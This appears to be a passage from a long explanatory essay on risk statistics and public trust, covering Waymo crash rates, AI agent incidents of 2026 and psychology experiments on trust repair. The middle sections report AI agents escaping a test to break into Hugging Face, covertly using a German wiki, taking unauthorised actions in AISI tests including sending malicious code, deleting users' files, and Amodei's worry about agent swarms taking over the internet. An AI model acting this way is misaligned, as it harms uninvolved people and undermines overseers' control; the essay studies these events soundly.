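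But the formula assumes that nobody has died. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash up to the end of 2024. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several cars that had stopped at a traffic light, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another. Waymo did not cause that crash, but the comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, for both Waymo and human drivers, so this one has to count. Waymo reports three crashes with a serious injury or a death and doesn't list deaths separately, so at most three can have been fatal, unless one is missing from the count because Waymo failed to obtain a police report.

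The 1.09 rate is also the wrong one to compare with Waymo's record, because it counts deaths rather than vehicles in crashes. A crash that kills one person often involves two or more vehicles. The IIHS data allow a fairer comparison. On ordinary roads in Waymo's areas, human-driven vehicles were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles.

If the fleet has had one fatal crash, it has to drive enough miles, n, that a fleet with the benchmark fatal crash rate, r, would have had two or more 95% of the time. Solving e^(−rn)(1 + rn) = 0.05 gives rn = 4.74, compared with 2.996 for no fatal crashes. The table extends the calculation to three fatal crashes.

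| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at RAND's 1.09 | Miles needed at the local 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

On the fairer benchmark, Waymo's mileage in June was enough to show that its cars crash fatally no more often than human drivers if they had had only one fatal crash, but not if they had had two or three. Showing that fatal crashes are at least 80% rarer would take much more driving, about 680 million miles even with no fatal crashes. Waymo makes neither claim and says it has not yet driven far enough to test its fatal crash rate.

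### Where the averages run out

Waymo's record on injuries is now strong in the cities where it has driven longest, but in a new city it takes time to gather enough data to judge. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% higher than human drivers', based on only two crashes over a distance that Collision Repair Mag reports was about 555,000 miles. The true rate could have been anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to more than three times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

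In Atlanta, it is too early to tell whether Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo reports a 100% reduction there because it has had none in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over that distance. A fleet just as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. Crashes with less serious injuries are common enough to compare already. Waymo has had about seven, while human drivers would have had 56.

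These five cities get hardly any snow, so driving there can't show how the cars handle it. Only two of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads, but we can't tell whether that is a low rate without knowing how many miles the cars drove in the rain. Both comparisons leave out freeways. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so a low crash rate there doesn't show how they would drive on an unmapped country road.

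### School buses and closed lanes

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo had installed new software by 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 cars in December (Wilson, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, 2026), but its cars kept passing buses. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after the fix (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Waymo responds that it has had no citations since March.

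The regulator's count shows that the new software did not end the problem. We can't tell from the count whether the software made it rarer, because Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, compared with 171 million in all the years before. A fair judgement would also require knowing how often human drivers pass stopped school buses.

The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so these incidents add nothing to the crash rates. Passing a stopped bus is dangerous even when no child is crossing and no crash results. Even if such mistakes did lead to injuries, they could easily have little effect on the average. Suppose that one in 1,000 human injury crashes is of a particular kind, or about one of the 1,024 in the table. If Waymo's cars had ten such crashes, they would be ten times as dangerous as people in that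 situation, but the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%. Parents at the bus stop would be right to consider the 82% irrelevant to their concern.

The problem also became known because someone filmed it. The people who noticed and complained supplied evidence that crash statistics, the experts' best measure, could not have provided.

More faults led Waymo to issue two recalls on the same day in November 2026, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One was because cars had driven into closed freeway lanes, and the other was because cars did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Cars had entered closed lanes 11 times. Waymo had no final repair for that fault, so it kept the cars off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

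These recalls cover the whole fleet because every car runs much the same software. One fault can therefore affect every car, the same risk of common-mode failure as with a shopping agent that has a million users. But a good repair also reaches every car, an advantage human drivers don't have. The school bus case is worrying mainly because the repair seems not to have worked.

In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an inquiry into a Waymo car that had struck a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries. The inquiry may find a fault that needs fixing. But Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 93, so news of one such crash should hardly change anyone's estimate of the overall danger.

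### Has fear followed the record?

In May 2018, two months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, AAA reported that the share of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle had risen from 63% to 73% (Insurance Journal, *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles*, 2018). By 2021 the share had fallen to 54%. It then rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023 and was 66% in 2024 (Teslarati, 2024). The fall to 61% in 2025 is barely larger than chance would explain in samples of about 1,000.

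Fear was higher in 2025 than in 2021, although Waymo's cars had driven tens of millions of miles in between and crashed less often than human drivers. Accidents don't explain all of the increase, since AAA published its 2023 figure months before a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that comfort with robotaxis fell over those years, while comfort with fully automated subways and trains rose.

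Drivers' fear does not necessarily mean they ignored the evidence. AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general, and only Waymo has published enough mileage for anyone to calculate a comparable crash rate. A driver who would ride in a Waymo but not in an unknown firm's car could truthfully say that self-driving cars frighten them.

Better understanding of the technology has not brought more confidence either. The research firm J.D. Power found that 58% of Americans could correctly define full automation in 2026, up from 43% two years earlier, but its confidence index had not changed (Pavlov, 2026, *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*). This is more evidence against the deficit model, but it is weak, because people can know what full automation means without knowing how often the cars crash.

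Riding in a driverless car might persuade people whom a definition does not, but few have tried it, even in cities with the service. In a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 people in Los Angeles County, only 5% had recently used a driverless taxi, and most doubted that it was safe (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). That is about 64 riders, so any percentage for riders alone could be off by 12 points in either direction. An early AAA survey, reported in Automotive Fleet, found that drivers whose cars had semi-autonomous features were 75% more likely to trust the technology. AAA thought that experience had eased their fears, but people who already trusted the technology may have been more willing to buy it. Researchers would have to offer free rides to randomly chosen people to separate these two explanations.

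Even then, more trust would not mean that riders were better at judging safety. Someone who takes 100 five-mile trips has about one chance in 3,000 of an injury crash at Waymo's rate and one in 530 at the human rate, so almost everyone would complete the trips without one either way. Riders soon learn whether the car brakes smoothly, but they need the pooled crash record to judge whether it is safer than a taxi driver.

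### Which worries the record answers

The fear drivers most often reported to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety was a malfunction. For an adult taking a Waymo across Phoenix on a dry day, the crash record is good reason for reassurance. The software does malfunction, but the cars injure people much less often than human drivers do. A leaflet with the injury figures and their ranges would honestly reassure this passenger, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to ride in another company's car, or in any driverless car in a snowstorm.

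Other objections have little to do with crashes. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that 73% of Britons in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains* were uneasy about driverless cars, the most of any country in the survey, and that job losses were their greatest fear. A taxi driver who believes Waymo's figures may worry more because of them, since a safer robotaxi is a stronger competitor. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans polled in June 2026 supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. Even if Waymo halved its crash rate again, they still wouldn't know who is accountable for the remaining crashes.

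## AI agents in use and the incidents of 2026

Nobody publishes counts of AI agents' tasks and failures comparable to Waymo's figures for miles and crashes. The evidence on whether unease about agents reflects a real danger therefore comes mostly from individual incidents that someone decided to make public. Three such incidents became public within about seven weeks in the summer of 2026.

### Who knew what, and when

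From May, OpenAI agents used a little-visited German wiki for programmers as a message board. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Later that month, agents took unauthorised and potentially harmful action against real people and organisations during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AISI's *Incident Report*, and Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters story *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, which revealed the wiki incident.

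| | Hugging Face | AISI's test | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 8 to 13 July | 25 to 28 July | About two months from May |
| When the organisation running the agents knew | 20 July | 28 July | Weeks before 4 September |
| When the public heard | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | By 4 August | 4 September, from Reuters |
| Who discovered it | Hugging Face and OpenAI, separately | AISI | OpenAI, then outside researchers |

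OpenAI took a week to find out what its agents had done to Hugging Face. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data were affected, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Yet one OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was.

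The agents obtained limited private data and credentials from Hugging Face and copied some private test data to a public page. OpenAI's customers lost nothing, but the agents harmed Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI published its own, and outsiders could compare the two.

AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of discovering the problem, and told GitHub, the software site where much of the activity took place, before publishing. It has found no resulting real-world harm. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a volunteer maintainer rejected it. AISI acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour and that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

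The wiki incident was the easiest for outsiders to check, although OpenAI had not disclosed it. Researchers working with the nonprofit Nightingale used public pages and server logs to find more than 15,000 edits by agents in late August. The harm was modest, mainly the time a moderator spent deleting pages. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had kept the incident quiet for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident after the story appeared, but denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and pointed out that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

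On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents, the earliest from October 2025 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies had to expand their first accounts of what their agents had done.

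Agents can therefore act outside their instructions, and the companies may not notice or may not say so, as some people feared. How often this happens in ordinary use is a separate question. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that none of the incidents OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed between 21 July and 4 August took place in ordinary commercial use. They happened in tests with weaker safeguards than customers normally get.

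### The call to slow down

The incidents changed what some of the best-informed people would say in public. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described AI as an intellect "we don't fully understand" in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026). He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. Two days later the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing his company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

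On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed. Amodei's most alarming claim was that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But he called this "my worry" about what could happen if nobody improved the safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how people build and govern it.

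AISI also acknowledged that it did not know how likely the behaviour was outside tests, or when its agents had understood that their actions were real.

Sceptics objected to the word "rogue", which Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides important issues. The word suggests a machine that has turned against its owners, but AISI concluded that its agents were trying to complete their assigned task. Many security experts also thought basic controls would have prevented many of the incidents. OpenAI partly agreed, blaming both its own weak controls and the unexpectedly fast growth of its models' abilities.

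The sceptics are right about the word "rogue", but the maintainer who received malicious code from an agent was in the same danger no matter why the agent sent it. If ordinary precautions would have been enough, the problem is easier to fix than "rogue" implies, though it is less reassuring that leading laboratories had not taken them.

Other critics wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products, according to Pinsent Masons, another law firm. The record makes this seem unlikely, because Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and a company looking for publicity would hardly have kept the wiki incident quiet.

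The suspicion is more plausible for the call to slow down. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case for concentrating power with Anthropic. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype and of trying to write rules in its own favour. Some of the measures the company asked for, such as blocking sales of advanced chips to China, would burden it little, but others would burden it more, including a law that would let the government block unsafe models, Anthropic's among them. The New York legislator Alex Bores said that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. One practical check is therefore to compare Amodei's essay with what Anthropic's lobbyists support over the next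 year.

Altman's agreement adds less evidence than it seems to, because he and Amodei were reacting to the same incident and Altman had already read Amodei's essay. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity because he gave up a job, though he could still be wrong. Amodei's position is somewhat more credible because it changed as the models did. He considers the 2023 open letter calling for a pause premature, because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

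Even so, the evidence for Amodei's warning is uneven. Hugging Face itself documented the attack it suffered, but Amodei extrapolates from that attack to a swarm that could take over the internet, and nobody has practice at making such forecasts. If no such attack has happened by September 2027, it will still be unclear whether he was wrong or companies improved their safeguards because of warnings like his.

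### The November outages

Two months later, many people suspected that AI had caused a series of technical failures, though there was no evidence that it had. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the failures. Microsoft's email and other services went down on 11 November, and on 13 November a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had trouble on 16 November, as did Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) on 17 November. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that the failures set off panic-buying.

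The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix and said "AI / agents" did not cause it.

Seven outages in seven days look suspicious, but clusters like this can occur by chance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that outages this noticeable happen twice a week on average and have nothing to do with one another. The chance of seven or more in a given week is then about 0.45%, so the chance of at least one such week in a year is

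1 − (1 − 0.0045)^52 ≈ 21%.

The official denials deserve moderate weight. Companies and governments are reluctant to admit attacks, and news of a real attack on an unclassified CIA system came from an unnamed source that same month. But Microsoft gave a specific cause, and a denial that proved false would embarrass it badly.

AI may still have played an indirect part in one outage. In October, AI helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some NSA systems did not restart properly after the fixes were installed. If so, people who blamed an AI attack were wrong about the cause, though they were right that AI was putting new strain on old systems.

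Some of the unease was more about dependence than about AI. A content creator told the Associated Press that the outages made people realise "how many parts of their lives they've handed over" to systems they do not understand. Evidence that no agent was involved does not address that concern. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, finds it scarier that the outages were not attacks.

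The PHP flaws had also raised the fear that criminals with AI tools would attack huge numbers of websites before their owners could install the fixes. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had no reports of mass attacks. The lack of reports doesn't show that the fear was unfounded, because the flaws were real and the quick repairs may have prevented mass attacks. The precautions also had a downside, if Clayton is right about the NSA.

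### Why there is no failure rate

The best argument against general alarm is that people already use agents heavily without known serious harm. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday at the company in September (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). At that rate, an organisation of 1,000 people would use about 68,000 agent-workdays a month. If even one in 1,000 ended in serious harm, there would be about 68 cases a month, which would be hard to hide. AISI also saw no clear sign that agents outside tests were behaving as its own had.

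Ordinary use has nevertheless caused harm. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. In July its *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) recorded that OpenAI's model had deleted users' files and entire business databases without their consent. The research organisation METR collected 24 cases from public documents for *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and believes most of them occurred in real use.

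Calculating the rate of harms per task requires the number of harms and the number of tasks, and neither is available. Even a single well-documented event can produce very different counts. AISI ran its test 122 times.

| What someone counts | Number | Per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents, as the AI Incident Database counts them | 1 | 0.8 |
| Runs in which an agent took unauthorised action | 10 | 8.2 |
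| Unauthorised actions | 19 | 15.6 |

The results also varied by model. Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, or 21% of the 43 times AISI ran it. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or 3% of its 35 runs. Neither rate would apply to a bank's shopping agent, because AISI had switched off safeguards and allowed open internet access. The runs weren't independent either, since some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

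Public databases make incidents harder to count. The OECD's monitor has three AI-written entries on the German wiki incident. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* puts the events in spring 2024, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* puts their start in May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* combines them with the attack on Hugging Face. Counting entries would give three incidents instead of one, spread over several years.

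Other incidents never reach a database. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in its six September reports during the previous six months. One incident dated from October 2025, so OpenAI must have taken more than four months to notice it. Companies that publish more also look worse. Of METR's 24 public cases, 21 came from documents Anthropic released about its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split reflects the companies' publishing habits more than the relative safety of their agents. According to The Decoder, METR has since urged companies to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth.

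Nobody has agreed on what counts as a task. An agent-workday might contain one long piece of research or 1,000 purchases, and the chance of harm depends on what the agent can access. Miles are a crude measure for cars, but every company measures them the same way.

The systems also change too fast to build up a record. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than two months after the reports of GPT-5.6 deleting files. Suppose the bank's agent makes 10,000 purchases a day and the bank replaces its model after 120 days. If none of those 1.2 million purchases goes badly wrong, the calculation used for Waymo's fatal crashes gives an upper limit on the failure rate of

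2.996 ÷ 1,200,000 ≈ 1 in 400,000.

If customers notice and report only half of the failures, the limit doubles to about one in 200,000. The record also has to start over with the next model.

### Reassurance before and after the summer

Judged by the six questions, the public could have concluded little from reassurance in May 2026. That month OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which listed loss of control among the risks it managed and explained how it would detect, investigate and report critical incidents. OpenAI's experts had plenty of feedback on earlier models, but only about failures their monitoring caught. By September they had learned a good deal from the failures it had missed. Yet OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's, so some of that experience may already be out of date (Nolan, 2026,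 *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

The summer's events were most informative about whether the companies would disclose bad news. A customer who had heard of no incidents in June could infer almost nothing from that, because OpenAI's agents were already using the wiki. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says OpenAI refused to answer. No US law required it to disclose them. European rules set deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the agents' use of the wiki doesn't clearly fit either category, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains. OpenAI has since published voluntary reports, which make its silence somewhat more informative, though it still decides what to report. AISI's reassurance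 deserves more weight because it came in the same document as an embarrassing account of AISI's own mistakes.

Independent checking improved but was still limited. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment and say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI restricted them to events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The AI researcher David Krueger told Fortune that groups like METR depend on the companies' goodwill for access. Nightingale, by contrast, could read a public wiki without anyone's permission. Amodei acknowledges a similar limit in Anthropic's long safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing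 what to include and omit".

OpenAI's statement that its customers' data were safe addresses the worries of ChatGPT users, but it doesn't help the owner of a small website who fears that what happened to the wiki could happen to their site. The most relevant reassurance for the woman with the coat is that these incidents happened in tests, but she would still need to know how her bank's agent behaves with its normal safeguards on.

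It is less clear that public worry rises and falls with the hazard. Poll results hardly changed over the summer, and in November people suspected AI after outages that no agent is known to have caused. Specialists' worry followed events more closely, since Pachocki and Amodei both called for slower progress soon after the incidents.

The dispute about slowing down AI development involves both facts and values. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, arguing that China would not pause, and said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters." Negotiators could test whether China would pause. But whether falling behind is worse than a higher chance of losing control of AI is a value judgment, which neither a laboratory nor a finance minister can make for everyone else.

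## Experiments on how trust falls and is repaired

The companies behind the incidents of 2026 want to regain the public's trust. Whether they can depends on how much trust a failure destroys and whether an apology or explanation can restore any of it. Psychologists have tested both, mostly with fictional news stories about power plants and with robots set up to fail.

### Bad news about a nuclear plant

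Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that disputes over risk are a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by social and technological changes that keep destroying trust, and not a result of public ignorance or irrationality. To study how trust is destroyed, he asked people to rate how much each of 45 invented news items about the managers of a nuclear plant would raise or lower their trust, as if it were the only news they had heard (Slovic, 1998, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*).

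Bad news affected trust more than good news did. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, report a reanalysis of the answers, which ran from −7 to +7. The average bad item lowered trust by 4.73 points, and the average good item raised it by 3.07. Slovic concluded that people build trust slowly but can lose it "in an instant", a claim researchers call the asymmetry principle.

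Such a reaction can be quite reasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors find falsified records each year at 20% of badly run plants and 1% of well-run ones. The discovery multiplies the odds that a plant is badly run by 20. A year without such a discovery multiplies them by only 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.81, because most badly run plants also get through the year without one. It would take about 14 clean years to cancel out one bad one:

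20 × 0.81^14 ≈ 1.

Good news could affect trust as strongly as bad news if badly run plants rarely produced it. In Slovic's survey, giving a local board the authority to close the plant raised trust most. Managers with something to hide would probably resist such a board. Giving money to local charities, which any plant can do, raised trust least.

### What people already thought

Many people disliked nuclear power before they saw Slovic's list, so they may have found the bad news more believable. Eiser and White describe a test of this idea. Participants read six good and six bad news items about either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which they viewed less negatively. Bad news about the nuclear industry again lowered trust more than good news raised it, but good news had the larger effect for the pharmaceutical industry.

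Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views, but among people in the middle, bad news still had more effect than good. Prior opinion therefore explains part of this asymmetry, but probably not all of it. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, also found that both the type of news and people's initial trust mattered.

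Opinions can also stay fairly stable after a real disaster. Eiser happened to survey people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl explosion, and surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition to a plant about 16 kilometres away and to building new plants had grown, but only modestly, and people's earlier answers still predicted their later ones well. This is only indirect evidence about trust, because the survey asked about nuclear power rather than its managers. Respondents could also reasonably have thought that they could learn little about British reactors from a Soviet accident.

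Lost trust can return fairly quickly. In *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, James and Marks (2006) used European survey data to track the share of Britons who had confidence in the companies, universities and government bodies responsible for biotechnology. This share fell from 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999, amid heavily reported scares about modified potatoes and harm to butterflies. By 2002 it had risen to 50%, even though news had broken in 2000 that up to 600 farms had unknowingly planted unapproved modified seed. A rise of 16 points in three years seems inconsistent with the idea that trust always recovers slowly. However, press coverage became more favourable after 1999, so many weak pieces of good news could have outweighed a few strong pieces of bad news.

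### Policies, mistakes and cover-ups

Slovic's list mixed single events, such as an accident at a plant in another state, with policies, such as careful selection and training of staff. Eiser and White describe a follow-up study that compared the two. The table shows average changes in trust in a nuclear plant's managers, on a scale from −3 to +3.

| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Single event | +0.83 | −1.55 |
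| Policy | +1.69 | −1.68 |

The asymmetry appeared for events but not for policies. A policy covers many future cases, so people reasonably give it more weight than one good deed. By this reasoning, a bank would gain more trust from a policy of refunding every disputed purchase within a day than from a story about one customer who got a refund. But the study's participants could take the policies as fact, while the bank's customers have to judge whether it will follow its own policy.

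Another experiment tested how people react to different kinds of mistake. Participants read eight short stories in which the plant's managers judged a situation dangerous or safe, were right or wrong, and were open about it or not. Announcing a false alarm raised trust, even more than announcing a real danger that managers had detected. Missing a real danger lowered trust, and lowered it much more if managers concealed the mistake than if they admitted it. The admitted mistake was serious, because managers had ignored corrosion in a tank and toxic material had leaked out.

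People are right to react strongly to a cover-up, because neighbours who know that the managers hide problems can no longer take a year without reported problems as a sign that nothing went wrong. The size of the difference is less certain, since the experiment had only one story for each combination and some stories may have sounded worse than others. It also tested only one false alarm at a time, and Eiser and White expect that people would stop tolerating false alarms after several in a row.

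### Trust in motives and confidence in performance

People can doubt a company's motives or its competence. In *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context*, Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003) use "trust" for the belief that someone shares our values and would act as we would, and "confidence" for an expectation based on past performance. After 300 correct purchases, a customer may have confidence that her bank's shopping agent will order the right coat, but still not trust it to choose the best shop for her over one that pays the bank a commission. She may also trust a consumer group but have no confidence in its software.

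Siegrist and colleagues surveyed 1,313 Swiss citizens about electromagnetic fields, such as those from power lines and phone masts. Both trust and confidence were linked to willingness to accept such fields in the neighbourhood. The statistical model fitted the data very well only after the researchers made minor changes to it, so it needs to be tested on new data. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, acknowledges that most studies in this field are surveys, which give limited information about whether people accept a technology because they trust its managers or trust the managers because they like the technology.

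An experiment by Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), reported in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, supports the distinction. The past quality of advice and similarity of values separately influenced how people responded to advice about risk. How much trust matters may also depend on the issue. According to *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model*, the link between trust and perceived risk varies with how morally important people consider the issue and how familiar they are with it.

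A customer who doubts whose interests the agent serves may therefore be more impressed if the bank gives up the commission than if it publishes a low failure rate.

### From one AI to all the others

A failure can also reduce trust in people or systems that had nothing to do with it. In one experiment that Eiser and White describe, a doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, and participants then had less trust in doctors in general.

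In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung tested whether people generalise more from an AI's failure than from a person's. In 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, they compared reactions to mistakes by AI systems and by people in government work, such as allocating disability benefits. Participants who learned of an AI's failure were more inclined to expect another AI to fail than those who learned of a person's failure were to expect another person to fail.

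Longoni and colleagues attribute this to how similar AI systems seem to one another, and they report that perceived similarity helped to explain the effect. People tend to see members of groups they don't belong to as more alike, and participants felt they had much less in common with algorithms than with human officials. The researchers warn that a faulty system could discourage people from applying for other public services. One such system, in Michigan, wrongly accused tens of thousands of residents of fraud.

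In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) studied deliberate wrongdoing instead of mistakes. In their first experiment, with 720 participants, a chatbot or human assistant either installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind, or installed ordinary software and followed the rules. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely chatbot or human assistants in general were to behave immorally. The wrongdoing raised the average rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for humans. The rise was larger for chatbots, but the difference between the two rises was small enough to be due to chance.

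In the second experiment, which had 684 participants, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans. Ezal's wrongdoing still lowered people's opinion of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but did not affect their opinion of humans in general when Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard.

The label may be unfair to the participants. Most of them knew far more about humans than about AIs, and one more case matters less when the record is long, just as one more train crash hardly changes the estimated risk of rail travel. The second experiment at the same time introduced the name, widened the groups and asked everyone about both groups, so it cannot show which change stopped people from generalising about humans.

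### When it makes sense to generalise

Whether one AI's failure is evidence about another depends on what the two have in common.

| What the two systems share | What a failure in one suggests about the other |
|---|---|
| The same model, instructions and safeguards | It probably has the same fault |
| The same model, but different safeguards | It may make the same bad decision, but the safeguards may limit the damage |
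| The same maker, but different models | The maker may have tested both badly, or may be hiding faults in both |
| Similar training methods, but different makers | It may share a general weakness, such as obeying instructions planted in web pages |
| Only the name "AI" | Very little |

The government systems that Longoni and colleagues discuss were unlikely to be similar, because agencies built their own or bought them from different contractors. People who expected all of them to share a fault were probably overgeneralising. Even the most advanced models can differ considerably, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's seemed to in AISI's tests.

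But customers often don't know which model a product uses. Suppose that a model turns out to have a serious fault, that 40% of banks' shopping agents run on it, and that 90% of those agents have the fault, compared with 5% of the others. A customer who doesn't know which model her bank uses should put the chance that her agent has the fault at

(0.40 × 0.90) + (0.60 × 0.05) = 39%.

If the bank can show her that it uses another model, the chance falls from 39% to 5%. Her worry was reasonable, and this one fact removes most of it. If the bank says only that its agent is safe, the chance stays at 39%, or rises if she takes the vague answer as a bad sign.

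If a company hid one model's failure, people have reason to doubt what it says about all its models, even those that differ from the one that failed. They have less reason to doubt its competitors, unless the same weak disclosure rules apply to them.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

Trust repair is anything an organisation or system does to restore trust after a failure, such as apologising, explaining, promising to do better, paying compensation or reforming. Most experiments on trust repair in AI use robots. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan combined 22 such studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared trying to repair trust with doing nothing. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was, in Esterwood's words, "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human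 trust*).

The reason for the failure may matter as much as the wording of the apology. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), participants followed a human or robot partner through a simulated military mission and ran into a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation restored participants' belief in the partner's ability, goodwill and integrity, while the second restored only their belief in its ability. The results did not differ between human and robot partners.

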